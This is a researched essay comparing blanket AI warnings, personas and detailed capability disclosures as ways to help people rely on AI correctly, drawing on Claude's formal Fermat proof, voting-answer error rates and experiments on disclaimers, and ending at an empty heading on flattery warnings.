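# Simple Warnings and Detailed Capability Information: Which Helps People Rely on AI Correctly?

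## Two ways of telling users what an AI can do

AI companies have two ways of telling users how much to rely on their systems. One is a short, general warning, such as that the AI can make mistakes or that users should treat it like an overconfident intern. The other is information about how well the AI performs particular tasks, which developers mostly publish in long technical documents. The question is which of the two leads people to use an AI's answers when they are good and look elsewhere when they are bad.

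The limits of chatbots are harder to learn than those of earlier machines. A spelling checker does one job, and its users learn roughly where it fails. A chatbot will attempt almost any request in the same fluent prose. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) warn in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that this versatility can make a chatbot seem competent at everything, which hides its weaknesses in particular fields.

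### Claude in autumn 2026

Claude, the family of AI models made by the American company Anthropic, is a good example of how uneven that competence can be. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages, but a computer can check a proof only if every step is written in a formal language, in this case Lean. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who has a five-year grant to formalise a proof of the same theorem, compiled the code himself and ran a checking program on it. He wrote on his blog, in Xena's *FLT*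 (2026), that the proof passed and went much further than he had promised his funder.

A month later, Claude did poorly on a task most people would consider far easier. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned a test in which seven AI products were given questions exactly as voters type them into Google. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reported that on voting logistics, such as deadlines and required steps, Claude was wrong or outdated in one answer in three. Microsoft's Copilot was wrong or outdated in one in four, and ChatGPT in one in ten. The rate across all seven products was 13.9%.

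The two results do not describe exactly the same system. An internal research model wrote the proof. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes that model as roughly comparable to the public Claude Fable 5.1. Dozens of agents (copies of the model that work through a task with tools) shared the job under a researcher's direction. Early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project, and a platform built for formal mathematics fixed that. Gardner names the products in the voting test but not the model versions behind them. In mid-October, Anthropic also announced that Claude would draw on official voting data from the nonprofit Democracy Works, as The News International reported in *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026). The October figure may therefore not hold for the Claude that people consulted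 on Election Day. What Claude can do depends a good deal on what its makers have connected it to, and any description of its abilities must also account for that.

People also encountered this weakness in practice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) found that about 0.51% of American conversations with Claude in a one-week sample concerned elections or voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share was above 5% on Election Day and that most people with election questions wanted information, such as how to register.

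Suppose Anthropic had to describe both the Lean proof and the voting answers in one line. "Expert" would be about right for the proof but would overstate the reliability of the voting answers. "Unreliable intern" would suit the voting answers, but it might put a mathematician off a tool that could save years of work. "It can make mistakes" is true of both, so it doesn't help anyone tell them apart. An overall accuracy score has a similar weakness, because it averages over tasks on which the AI's reliability differs.

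The mathematician can also use Lean to check the proof, so nobody has to trust Claude to have got it right. No description of Claude covers this advantage. A voter who asks about a deadline can check the answer only by looking the deadline up, and then the chatbot has saved very little time.

### Forms of disclosure

A **blanket warning** is a short statement that applies one caution to everything an AI produces. The usual example is "AI can make mistakes", which chatbot makers display in various wordings.

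A **persona description** presents the AI as a kind of person or worker and so implies a general level of competence. In 2025 a briefing to New Mexico legislators described generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, as "Smart, Drunk, Biased, Supremely Confident Interns". The briefing explained each adjective. "Drunk" stood for unpredictable errors and invented information, and "supremely confident" for the way these systems present everything with equal certainty, right or wrong. The phrase is short and easy to remember. "Interns" is probably the most useful word in it, because people already know to give interns small jobs and check the results. As a guide to Claude in autumn 2026, the description would have understated its ability in mathematics. "Drunk" is also doubtful because much of the risk in the voting test was predictable from the choice of product, with Claude and Copilot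 together producing three quarters of the clear errors.

Detailed information about an AI's capabilities can help only to the extent that its errors cluster in kinds of task or case that users can recognise. If the errors fell at random, a general caution would be about all anyone could usefully say.

**Capability disclosure** is information on how well an AI performs on particular tasks or kinds of case. Gardner's error rates, produced by an outside tester, are an example. They are broken down by product and by language. The products refused, failed or gave no answer to 32% of voting questions in Spanish, against 14% for the same questions in English. Developers publish their own capability disclosures in model cards and system cards, which report a model's or system's intended uses, test results and limits. A usage policy instead sets a company's rules on what people may and may not do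 with its AI, and the AI can be bad at a task that the rules allow.

A **targeted warning** is short, like a blanket warning, but names a particular kind of failure or a kind of case the AI handles poorly. Anthropic used something close to one in 2024. When people asked Claude about elections, a pop-up directed them to the voting-information site TurboVote because the model lacked real-time information, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* Tech Policy Press' *How OpenAI, Google and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* reports that the company used election banners again in 2026, alongside the Democracy Works data.

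### Length, specificity, persona and timing

Length and specificity are separate properties, so the options go beyond a short vague line and a long precise document. The TurboVote pop-up was short and concerned one subject, while a ten-page essay on the fallibility of AI would still apply equally to every answer. Specificity lets readers trust an AI more in one situation than in another (researchers call the fineness of such distinctions resolution), and a single sentence can provide some of it.

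A message can be specific with or without a persona. For example, "an intern who drafts well and gets dates wrong" is specific and uses a persona. The New Mexico briefing mixed the two approaches. It used the intern phrase but also gave specific evidence, such as AI models awarding the same mathematics problems scores from 20% to 100%.

Messages also differ in when people see them. Anthropic could put the same sentence about voting deadlines in a system card, on the sign-up page, under every answer or only under answers about voting. A user may never open the system card, and may have forgotten the sign-up page by the time it matters. A line under every answer is subject to habituation, the decline in attention to a warning that people see repeatedly. The pop-up avoided some of these problems by appearing when the question came up, and a vaguer pop-up shown at the same moment would have avoided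 them too.

This affects how much an experiment can show. Suppose one group sees "AI can make mistakes" on a welcome page, another sees a table of error rates beside each task, and the second group makes better decisions. The table might have helped because it was specific, because people saw it at the right time, or because a longer text made them slow down. To find out which, researchers have to change one of these properties and hold the others constant.

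### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude towards an AI, while reliance means acting on its output. Ibrahim and colleagues illustrate the difference with a programmer who accepts AI-written code with security holes despite knowing enough to act differently. Trust makes reliance more likely, but reliance also depends on other things, such as the wish to save time or reduce workload. Someone in a hurry may copy an answer they half distrust. A message can therefore lower people's ratings of an AI on a questionnaire without changing their behaviour.

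Over-reliance means accepting wrong output, and under-reliance means rejecting or not using correct output. Older research on automation uses a similar pair of terms, misuse and disuse, which Ibrahim and colleagues trace to Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 work. Calibrated reliance means relying on an AI when it is likely to be right and not when it is likely to be wrong.

Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, sorts possible outcomes by whether the AI was correct and whether the user accepted its output. The table below applies this scheme to an invented case. A chatbot gives 90 answers about voting, 60 right and 30 wrong, the same proportion as for Claude in the October test.

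| User | Right answers accepted | Right answers rejected (under-reliance) | Wrong answers accepted (over-reliance) | Wrong answers rejected | Good decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 54 | 6 | 27 | 3 | 57 |
| Wary of everything | 30 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 45 |
| Wary in the right places | 54 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 69 |

The second user accepts 15 wrong answers, compared with the first user's 27, but also rejects 30 right answers and makes fewer good decisions overall. A warning that made the first user behave like the second would still count as a success if we measured only over-reliance. The third user over-relies exactly as much as the second but makes many more good decisions.

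Passi and colleagues describe two rates that distinguish these cases: the share of correct outputs that a user accepts and the share of incorrect outputs that the user rejects. The rates are 90% and 10% for the trusting user, and 50% and 50% for the generally wary user. Both pairs add up to 100% because each user accepts correct and incorrect outputs with the same probability, *p*, which makes the first rate *p* and the second 1 − *p*. The sum rises above 100% only when a user is more likely to accept correct outputs than incorrect ones, as the third user is (90% and 50%). A warning that only lowers *p* does not change the sum.

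A caution that makes people equally warier of all an AI's answers reduces the expected share of good decisions if the AI is right more than half the time. Suppose a share *a* of the answers is right and people accept each answer with probability *p*. The expected share of good decisions is then *ap* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *p*), which equals (1 − *a*) + (2*a* − 1)*p*. When *a* is more than one half, this share falls as *p* falls.

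Counting decisions treats all mistakes as equally bad, but often they are not. Gardner reports that 5.9% of the voting-logistics answers could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Someone who wrongly doubts a correct answer may lose only a few minutes on an official website. In the table, moving from the first user to the second avoids 12 cases of over-reliance but adds 24 cases of under-reliance, which reduces total harm if accepting a wrong answer does more than twice the harm of rejecting a right one. A blanket warning can therefore be worth having even if it improves nobody's calibration.

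Studies that report responses to only correct or only incorrect answers are therefore hard to interpret. Passi and colleagues cite an experiment by Goyal and others in which some participants received background information that helped them check an AI's answers. These participants agreed with incorrect answers 47% of the time, compared with 61% for those without the information, so they over-relied on the AI less. Judging whether their reliance was also better calibrated would require knowing how often each group accepted correct answers.

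The table also simplifies by assuming that each answer is either right or wrong. In the voting test, 13.9% of the logistics answers contained something inaccurate or outdated, more than twice the share that could mislead a voter. It isn't clear that a person who accepts a mostly correct answer with one outdated detail has relied on it too much.

There is also some disagreement about what counts as relying on AI correctly. Passi and colleagues use a distinction that Fok and Weld drew in 2023 between judging reliance by its outcome and judging it by the user's strategy. Judged by outcome, reliance is correct if the user accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Judged by strategy, it is correct if the user relies on the AI where it could be expected to do better than the user alone. Fok and Weld imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time.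 If the person is unsure and follows the AI, that is sensible even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong. By the same reasoning, a voter who has the election office's website open should not rely on a chatbot that is wrong one time in three, even if its answer happens to be correct.

Calibrated reliance fits the second approach because its definition depends on whether the AI is "likely to be right". Warnings and capability disclosures fit it too, since they can change what people expect of an AI on a kind of task but cannot show whether a particular answer is correct. Most experiments nevertheless score outcomes, as Passi and colleagues point out, so a participant who relies on a very accurate AI is counted as over-reliant when it makes one of its rare errors.

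## What a simple label and a detailed document can achieve in principle

A message about an AI can change how much people trust it overall, or it can help them trust it more on some tasks than on others. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) reviews research on autopilots, factory controllers and similar machines, and defines terms for this difference.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

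Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust in a machine and what the machine can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the machine's ability, and distrust is trust that falls short of it. Resolution is how finely a person's trust varies with the machine's ability, and it is poor when a large difference in ability produces only a small difference in trust. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to particular functions or circumstances. Someone with high functional specificity decides how much to trust each function of a system separately, and someone with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust as the system's ability changes over time or between situations.

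An invented example shows how a simple label and a detailed document can differ in what they achieve. A user has 100 tasks to do with an AI's help. The AI is right on 95% of the 80 type A tasks and 30% of the 20 type B tasks, for 82 correct answers overall. The user alone is right on 70% of each type.

A user who expects the AI to be right 82% of the time on every task is perfectly calibrated on average. Since 82% is better than the user's own 70%, this user accepts everything and gets 82 tasks right. Another user expects 80% on type A and 75% on type B. This user's trust has some functional specificity but poor resolution, because it differs by only 5 points between the two types while the AI's ability differs by 65. Both figures are still above 70%, so this user also accepts everything and gets 82 right. Users change their behaviour only when they expect the AI to be right less than 70%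 of the time on type B. They then do those 20 tasks alone, get 14 of them right instead of 6, and reach a total of 90.

| What the user does | Type A correct (of 80) | Type B correct (of 20) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the AI | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Accepts every answer | 76 | 6 | 82 |
| Ignores the AI on half of type B | 76 | 10 | 86 |
| Follows the AI on type A only | 76 | 14 | 90 |

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) names two of these totals. The "rational baseline" is the best score someone can get by either always following the AI or always ignoring it, which here is 82. The "rational benchmark" is the best score someone can get by deciding case by case on the available evidence, which here is 90 if the type of task is the only clue. A message that applies equally to every answer can raise people's score to 82 at most, unless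 it also leads them to look for more evidence. To get the other eight answers right, people need to know where the AI fails.

### What a blanket warning changes

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a signal from noise, makes the same point more generally. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, apply it to AI by treating correct advice as the signal. The hit rate *H* is the share of correct advice that a person follows, and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of incorrect advice that the person follows. Two quantities then describe the person's behaviour:

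- Discrimination, *d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*), measures how well the person tells correct advice from incorrect advice.
- Response bias, *c* = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)], measures the person's general readiness to accept advice. A negative value means a tendency to accept.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. In the earlier voting example, the trusting user has a *d′* of 0 and a *c* of about −1.28, the user who was wary of everything has 0 for both, and the user who was wary in the right places has a *d′* of about 1.28. A blanket warning can make the trusting user wary of everything by raising *c*, but it cannot raise *d′* because it applies equally to every answer.

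In the worked example, a user who accepts 80% of the AI's answers, whatever their type, scores 79.6 on average. A user who follows the AI on the 80 type A tasks relies on it just as often and gets 90. Guo and colleagues call the loss from following an AI on the wrong cases "discrimination loss" and separate it from the loss due to following it too often or too rarely. (They count only cases where the person and the AI disagree, since elsewhere the choice makes no difference.)

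As with the voting answers, a blanket warning can still be worth having if the AI's errors are harmful enough. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes over-reliance as a threshold for acceptance that is too lenient for the stakes, and reflexive suspicion as one that is too strict. Suppose each AI error does three times the harm of a human one. Accepting everything then causes 18 × 3 = 54 units of harm, and ignoring the AI causes 30, so a warning that put people off the AI altogether would be a clear improvement. Following the AI only on type A would reduce the harm further, to 18 units.

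A general message can also help people who start out relying on AI too much or too little, but only if it pushes them in the right direction. Berger and colleagues reanalysed more than 41,000 decisions from 10 datasets on subjects such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. People who first disagreed with the AI adopted its correct advice in 34% of cases and rejected its incorrect advice in 80%. Those averages give a *d′* of about 0.4 and a *c* of about 0.6, which means people distinguished poorly between good and bad advice and also leaned against the AI. The AI was right in roughly 21 of every 34 disagreements, so people would have got about 21 right by always switching to its answer. Their own choices got between 17 and 18 right. A blanket warning would probably have made them switch less often and do worse.

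The averages hide large differences between datasets, and two of these show when a simple message is enough. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. Berger and colleagues calculate that people would have done much better by simply taking more of the AI's advice. When judging whether book reviews were positive or negative, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, and people had almost no bias for or against its advice. General encouragement or caution would not have helped much with this task, and people needed a better way to tell which advice was good.

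People also tend to adjust their thresholds less than the odds and payoffs justify, a pattern researchers call "sluggish beta". *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) cites a large body of research that found this pattern.

The best reply to the signal-detection argument is that a warning may prompt people to check. A user who reads "AI can make mistakes" and looks things up may find some errors, even though the warning doesn't identify any. Suppose the user checks all 100 answers, catches half of the 18 errors without rejecting anything correct, and redoes those nine tasks with the usual 70% success rate. The score rises to 88.3, nearly as high as with the full document, but the user has to check every answer to reach it.

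### A document that few people read and a warning that many heed

A document can help only the people who use it. If a share *r* of users learn from a full capability disclosure to avoid the AI on type B, and everyone else accepts all of the AI's answers, the average score is 82 + 8*r*. If a one-line targeted warning instead covers half of type B, and a share *s* of users heed it, each of them does 10 more tasks alone and gets 7 right instead of 3, so the average is 82 + 4*s*. If 60% heed the warning, the average is 84.4. The document matches that average if 30% of users learn from it to avoid the AI on type B.

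More generally, a warning that names a fraction *f* of the AI's weak cases does better than the document when *f* × *s* is greater than *r*. Length does not directly affect this comparison, and where and when a message appears affects it only by changing *r* and *s*.

A warning and a document can also work together. The tests behind a document often make an accurate warning possible. If 10% of users read the document and 60% of the others heed the warning, the average is just under 85, higher than with either alone.

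These calculations rest on generous assumptions: all errors are equally harmful, readers remember and follow what they read, and the user's own work takes no effort. Doing a type B task alone gains the user only 0.4 of a correct answer, so neither message is useful if the user needs a larger gain to justify the effort. Reading also takes time. The document adds eight correct answers over 100 tasks, or 0.08 per task, so someone with one question has little reason to open it. Measured reading rates matter a great deal here, and low rates need not mean that users are careless.

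The sums also assume that users can tell type B from type A. If readers of the document sort tasks correctly 80% of the time, they wrongly do 16 type A tasks alone and hand four type B tasks to the AI, and their score drops from 90 to 84.4. If they sort correctly less than about 71% of the time, they do worse than people who never read the document. Even accurate error rates can therefore leave users worse off if they cannot recognise the categories.

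### Which error patterns people can learn

In *Beyond Accuracy* (2019), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied what makes an AI's weak cases easy to recognise. They call the line between the cases an AI gets right and those it gets wrong its "error boundary". A boundary is parsimonious if a simple rule describes it, and stochastic if the rule separates right from wrong only some of the time.

They tested both properties in a game. An AI called Marvin labelled objects on an assembly line as defective or sound. Players could not judge the objects themselves. They could either accept Marvin's label, which earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong, or press a button that found the correct answer and paid nothing. Accepting therefore made money on average only when Marvin was more than 80% likely to be right. Each version of the game had 25 paid online workers, and the researchers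 dropped the lowest-scoring quarter.

Players earned more when Marvin's errors followed one rule, such as red squares, than when they followed two, such as red squares and small circles. Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. Randomness in Marvin's errors also hurt performance. Players improved with practice when Marvin was wrong on 70% or 85% of the objects that fit the rule and always right on the rest. When Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects that fit the rule and 15% of the rest, players barely improved and made the best choice only about half the time. The payoffs may partly explain that result, because even a player who knew the rule would have gained only about one cent per object by accepting Marvin's labels on objects that didn't fit it.

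Nobody told the players the rule, so the experiment measures learning from experience rather than the effect of a disclosure. It is still relevant because a short message can usually describe a pattern that people learn easily. One player made most of her mistakes before about round 45. She first learned to distrust small red circles, then small blue ones, and only later realised that colour made no difference. A five-word label, "Marvin fails on small circles", would have given her the rule.

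Older research on automation also found that predictability affects trust and reliance. Lee and See report that a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large, constant one, and that people will rely on faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

Chatbot users may also struggle to judge each ability separately, because many abilities share one interface. In the factory simulations that Lee and See review, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower operators' trust in similar, independent ones. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, found that people separated their judgments less when a single AI did several tasks. Their 240 participants used a simulated assistant that was right on 30% of grammar questions, 60% of travel plans and 90% of questions about images, and they saw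 after each answer whether it was correct. Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher than others' at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. Within a task, participants revised their estimates at about half the rate required by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence.

The researchers treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard, which seems too strict because good work on one task is some evidence of ability on the next. But if users learn so slowly even when they can see the correct answer, they will probably learn even more slowly in ordinary use, where they often never find it out.

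Even a clear boundary leaves errors that no capability disclosure can identify. In the worked example, a user who follows the AI only on type A still accepts four wrong answers. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's ability on a question differs from the correctness of one answer because the model can answer the same question differently each time. Among questions on which a sampled answer was wrong, the study found some that the model almost always got right and others that it almost never did.

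### When the AI changes

Suppose an update raises the AI's accuracy on type B from 30% to 85%. Accepting every answer now gives 93 correct answers. A reader who still avoids the AI on type B, as the old document advised, gets 90, and one who follows the one-line warning gets 91.5. Both would now do better to accept every answer, but users with low temporal specificity, whose trust adjusts slowly when the AI changes, will be slow to do so.

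People who avoid the AI also lose the chance to see that it has improved. Lee and See explain that people don't use a system they distrust, so they learn little about it and their distrust persists. People may also keep obeying a warning that is no longer informative. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* describes experiments in which participants kept responding to a warning light that was unrelated to the system's state.

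Improving an AI can also cause the opposite problem. Bansal and colleagues found that a more accurate version of an AI can make the human and AI together perform worse if it introduces errors where users had learned to trust it. A document that hasn't been updated to cover these errors gives false reassurance.

The warning "AI can make mistakes" stays true throughout, which is an advantage. But a user who responds to it by ignoring the AI altogether loses more correct answers as the AI improves. Compared with accepting everything the AI says, ignoring it loses 12 correct answers before the update and 23 after it.

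### The case for and against a persona

A persona such as the intern is memorable and suggests a habit of checking. It also offers some guidance on tasks that no document lists, which is useful because people constantly ask chatbots for things that nobody has tested.

Lee and See describe a way of thinking that could make this work. People often decide how far to trust someone by putting them in a category, which takes less effort than weighing the evidence. For example, they trust an engineer they have never met because engineers are educated and regulated. Lee and See warn that such trust is fragile, particularly if people choose the wrong category, and they advise designers to carefully evaluate any humanlike presentation of a machine. The engineer example also suggests a weakness in the intern comparison, because shared training makes engineers alike in ways that matter, but nothing similar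 makes an AI resemble an intern.

How much this matters depends on whether the AI fails on the same tasks an intern would. Suppose a user who thinks of the AI as an intern accepts its work on tasks that look easy and personally does the 20 that look hardest. If those 20 are the type B tasks, the user gets 90, the same as a reader of the full document. If the type B tasks look easy and the 20 hardest-looking tasks are type A, the user gets only 77, five fewer than someone who accepts everything, because the persona led the user to do the wrong tasks personally.

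The bad case is realistic. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes AI as having a "jagged frontier" because it fails on some tasks that people find easy and succeeds on some that they find hard. Claude's formal proof and wrong voting answers fit that description. A human mathematician might not know a voting deadline either, but would usually realise this and say so.

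AI errors can differ from human ones in other ways:

- **Small changes can matter.** Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, trained an AI to play the video game Amidar about as well as a person. Its performance collapsed when they marked part of the board as already visited, which made the game no harder.
- **Repeating a question can change the answer.** As Yang and colleagues point out, one correct answer does not show that the model will be right the next time.
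- **Improvement follows a different course.** An intern usually learns from correction, while an update can change an AI's abilities overnight.
- **An AI has no job to protect.** Lee and See note that people may act reliably because they know how others see them. They found no such symmetry between people and machines.

Druce and colleagues paired experienced players of the strategy game StarCraft II with an AI helper. The players brought expectations from the AI opponents in commercial games, and many of these were badly wrong and hard to change. Explanations of the helper's behaviour improved both the players' understanding and their results, and the researchers found no significant improvement without them.

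People may not need an AI to resemble a person to use it well. Anthis and colleagues showed 577 American adults ten attempts by an AI to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors on either the simplest or the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents with one error to 24 with three and 21 with five. Bids averaged 23 cents when the errors were on simple diagrams and 25 cents when they were on complex ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. Which diagrams had errors did affect how useful participants expected AI to be, so the bids may not have captured the full effect.

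Anthis and colleagues suggest that users need a clear understanding of an AI's abilities, and that making the AI resemble a person is only one way to provide it. People know what to use a calculator for, even though it is nothing like a person. On this view, a persona is easiest to defend as a default for tasks where no better information exists. Even then, "check this before you use it" encourages the same habit without implying that the AI will make an intern's mistakes.

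## Experiments on general warnings about AI mistakes and bias

In theory, a general warning improves calibration only if it prompts people to check the AI's output. Researchers have tested such warnings on several thousand people. The simplest warnings, which mention only that AI can be wrong, have had small or uncertain effects. Warnings about flattery and persuasion have produced seemingly contradictory results.

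### Warnings that AI can make mistakes

*'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) tested ChatGPT's own warning line in a trial with 186 fourth-year medical students. The students diagnosed three written cases, choosing between two possible diagnoses for each. They then read feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that contradicted their choice and gave reasons why the other diagnosis was correct, and they could switch. Some students, chosen at random, also saw a prominent warning: "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." Students switched 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

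The trial was too small to show that the warning has no effect. The odds of switching were 1.09 times as high with the warning, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.46 to 2.59. From a starting rate of 15.3%, that interval corresponds to switching rates of about 8% to 32%, so the warning could have halved or doubled switching.

The students also rarely switched diagnoses, so a warning had little switching to prevent. On a scale where 0 means ignoring advice and 1 means adopting it completely, they averaged 0.15, half the average of 0.30 in a meta-analysis of earlier advice experiments. Kıyak and colleagues suggest that ChatGPT's credibility with the students was already near a "behavioural floor". If so, a more effective warning would have made them ignore even more of the advice. It is impossible to say whether that would have been good or bad, because the researchers wrote every case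 to fit both diagnoses. Among students who kept their original diagnosis, those who had seen the warning explained their disagreement more often than those who had not (60% compared with 51%), but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

Earlier evidence was more favorable to disclaimers. In *To Rely or Not to Rely*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) asked 400 online workers to answer two hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. Participants answered alone, saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and answered again, with a small bonus for good answers. The researchers made half of the LSAT advice wrong. For a quarter of the participants, the advice ended with "Remember to verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem" and an explanation that the AI might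 not know the whole context.

The table compares this group with people who saw the same advice without a disclaimer. It leaves out cases where the person and the AI already agreed. Each cell gives the figure without the disclaimer first, then the figure with it. For the jars, the results depend on how far people had to move towards the AI's estimate to count as following it.

| Task | Helpful advice followed | Harmful advice rejected | Sum |
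|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT questions | 66% → 71% | 44% → 56% | 110% → 127% |
| Jars: any move towards the advice | 91% → 91% | 15% → 22% | 106% → 113% |
| Jars: more than halfway | 80% → 74% | 39% → 47% | 119% → 121% |
| Jars: almost all the way | 47% → 39% | 68% → 79% | 115% → 118% |

On the LSAT questions, people who saw the disclaimer followed more of the correct advice and rejected more of the wrong advice. Their *d′*, a signal detection measure of how well they told correct advice from wrong, was about 0.7, compared with 0.3 for the others. There is little sign that the disclaimer made people look harder at the advice. Of the three groups that received some kind of help, the disclaimer group came closest to the control group in time spent on the advice.

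The LSAT result may be due to chance. Bo and colleagues tested three kinds of help and scored each in the four ways shown in the table, which makes 12 comparisons of how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice. Only the disclaimer's effect on the LSAT questions was significant (*p* = 0.04), and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. If none of the three kinds of help had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be a 46% chance of at least one significant result. The disclaimer group's final LSAT scores were not significantly better.

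The results for the jars look more like what the theory predicts. By the strictest measure, people who saw the disclaimer rejected 11 percentage points more of the harmful advice but also followed 8 percentage points less of the helpful advice, so they were more cautious but only slightly better at telling the two apart.

Two members of the same team had already tried a similar disclaimer in a real course. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues gave 199 computer science students at a Canadian university a GPT-4 tutor for a bonus assignment in spring 2024. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check it. Everyone answered the first question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. The tutor performed poorly on this question, and students on average lost marks by consulting it, although they became more confident in their answers.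 Those who saw the reminders lost an average of 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for the others. The difference, roughly a quarter of a standard deviation, narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.06).

The classroom test provides a lot of evidence about over-reliance but very little about under-reliance, because the tutor was mostly unhelpful. A student who ignored it would have done better than average. The reminders may have encouraged some useful effort, since students who saw them wrote slightly longer messages to the tutor (an average of 26 words, compared with 22). The reminders did not significantly change students' ratings of how trustworthy or helpful the tutor was. When Bo and colleagues asked students what else they would have liked to know about the tutor, many wanted information closer to capability disclosure, such as statistics on its accuracy.

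*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports the most encouraging result for a simple warning. It studied hallucinations, which are plausible statements that an AI has made up. A warning helped people spot hallucinations without making genuine content seem less accurate, and a warning must do both to improve calibration. Even with the warning, people detected only about 32% of minor hallucinations and 57% of major ones. Participants were also asked to rate accuracy, whereas someone using a chatbot to finish a piece of work may not be thinking about accuracy at all.

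### Longer cautions

A single line may be too short to affect anyone. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared ChatGPT's warning line with a much fuller warning. Participants read a one-sided article, written with ChatGPT, in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and high earners eventually benefit everyone. They then rated how much they agreed with statements on the subject and how much they trusted AI-generated information.

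The first experiment had 603 participants in six groups. ChatGPT's one-line warning appeared after the article and had no significant effect on either rating. For agreement with the article's ideas, the data were almost six times as likely if the warning had no effect as if it had one. Before reading the article, another group read a 174-word explanation of why AI produces biased and invented information. Their trust in AI fell, but the article influenced them just as much.

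In the second experiment, with 620 participants, a 301-word caution again lowered trust. It may also have weakened the article's influence a little (*d* = 0.25, where *d* is the difference between groups in standard deviations), but that result was not significant. After reading the article, a different group read a 77-word note stating that fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarising the main criticisms of the theory. This reduced the article's influence significantly (*d* = 0.36). The difference between the effects of the caution and the note was far from significant. Only people who received both ended up with views that the researchers could not distinguish from those of people who had never read the misleading article.

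The long caution was four times the length of the correction but did no better, and possibly worse. Spearing and colleagues suggest that its readers became suspicious of AI but did not know enough economics to find the flaws, which the correction identified. But the correction is a poor model for an AI company's warnings, because a company that knew which answers were wrong could fix them.

Blanket warnings can also be longer and more specific. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, showed 500 American adults five conversations in which a chatbot answered health questions. For 116 participants, the only caution was the line "AI can make mistakes" at the bottom of the screen. The other 384 first worked through a set of cards. Each card described one risk, gave an example of a bad answer and explained what was wrong with it. The cards covered either the risks of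 AI in general or those specific to health, and some participants also read about the features of AI that cause these risks.

People who had seen the cards trusted AI less for health information, averaging 2.73 on a five-point scale compared with 3.13 for the others (*d* = −0.45). The health-specific cards lowered trust more than the general ones (*d* = −0.26), while the explanations of causes made no significant difference. None of the cards made people more confident about deciding when to use AI for health questions.

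The cards were longer and more detailed than the one-line warning, came before the conversations, and made people pause, because each stayed on screen for at least five seconds and asked for a rating. Comparing the cards with the warning can't separate the effects of these differences. Comparing the two kinds of card isolates specificity better, since both groups did the same exercise, and suggests that specificity itself affects trust. Everyone saw either the cards or the one-line warning, so the experiment can't show whether that warning is better than none.

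The result on confidence is also hard to interpret. Someone who learns how chatbots fail might reasonably become less sure when to use one. Among people who saw only the one-line warning, those who understood AI less well were more confident about when to use a chatbot, so confidence is a doubtful sign of good judgement.

More promisingly, the cards put people off AI more for some purposes than for others. Compared with ordinary web search, AI became less attractive for medical questions and for help with living with a condition or impairment, but its appeal did not change significantly for emotional companionship or lifestyle advice. The cards may therefore have improved people's resolution, but only if AI really is weaker at the first two tasks than at the others. Zhou and colleagues did not measure that, nor did they observe anyone deciding whether to act on an answer.

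### Warnings about flattery and persuasion

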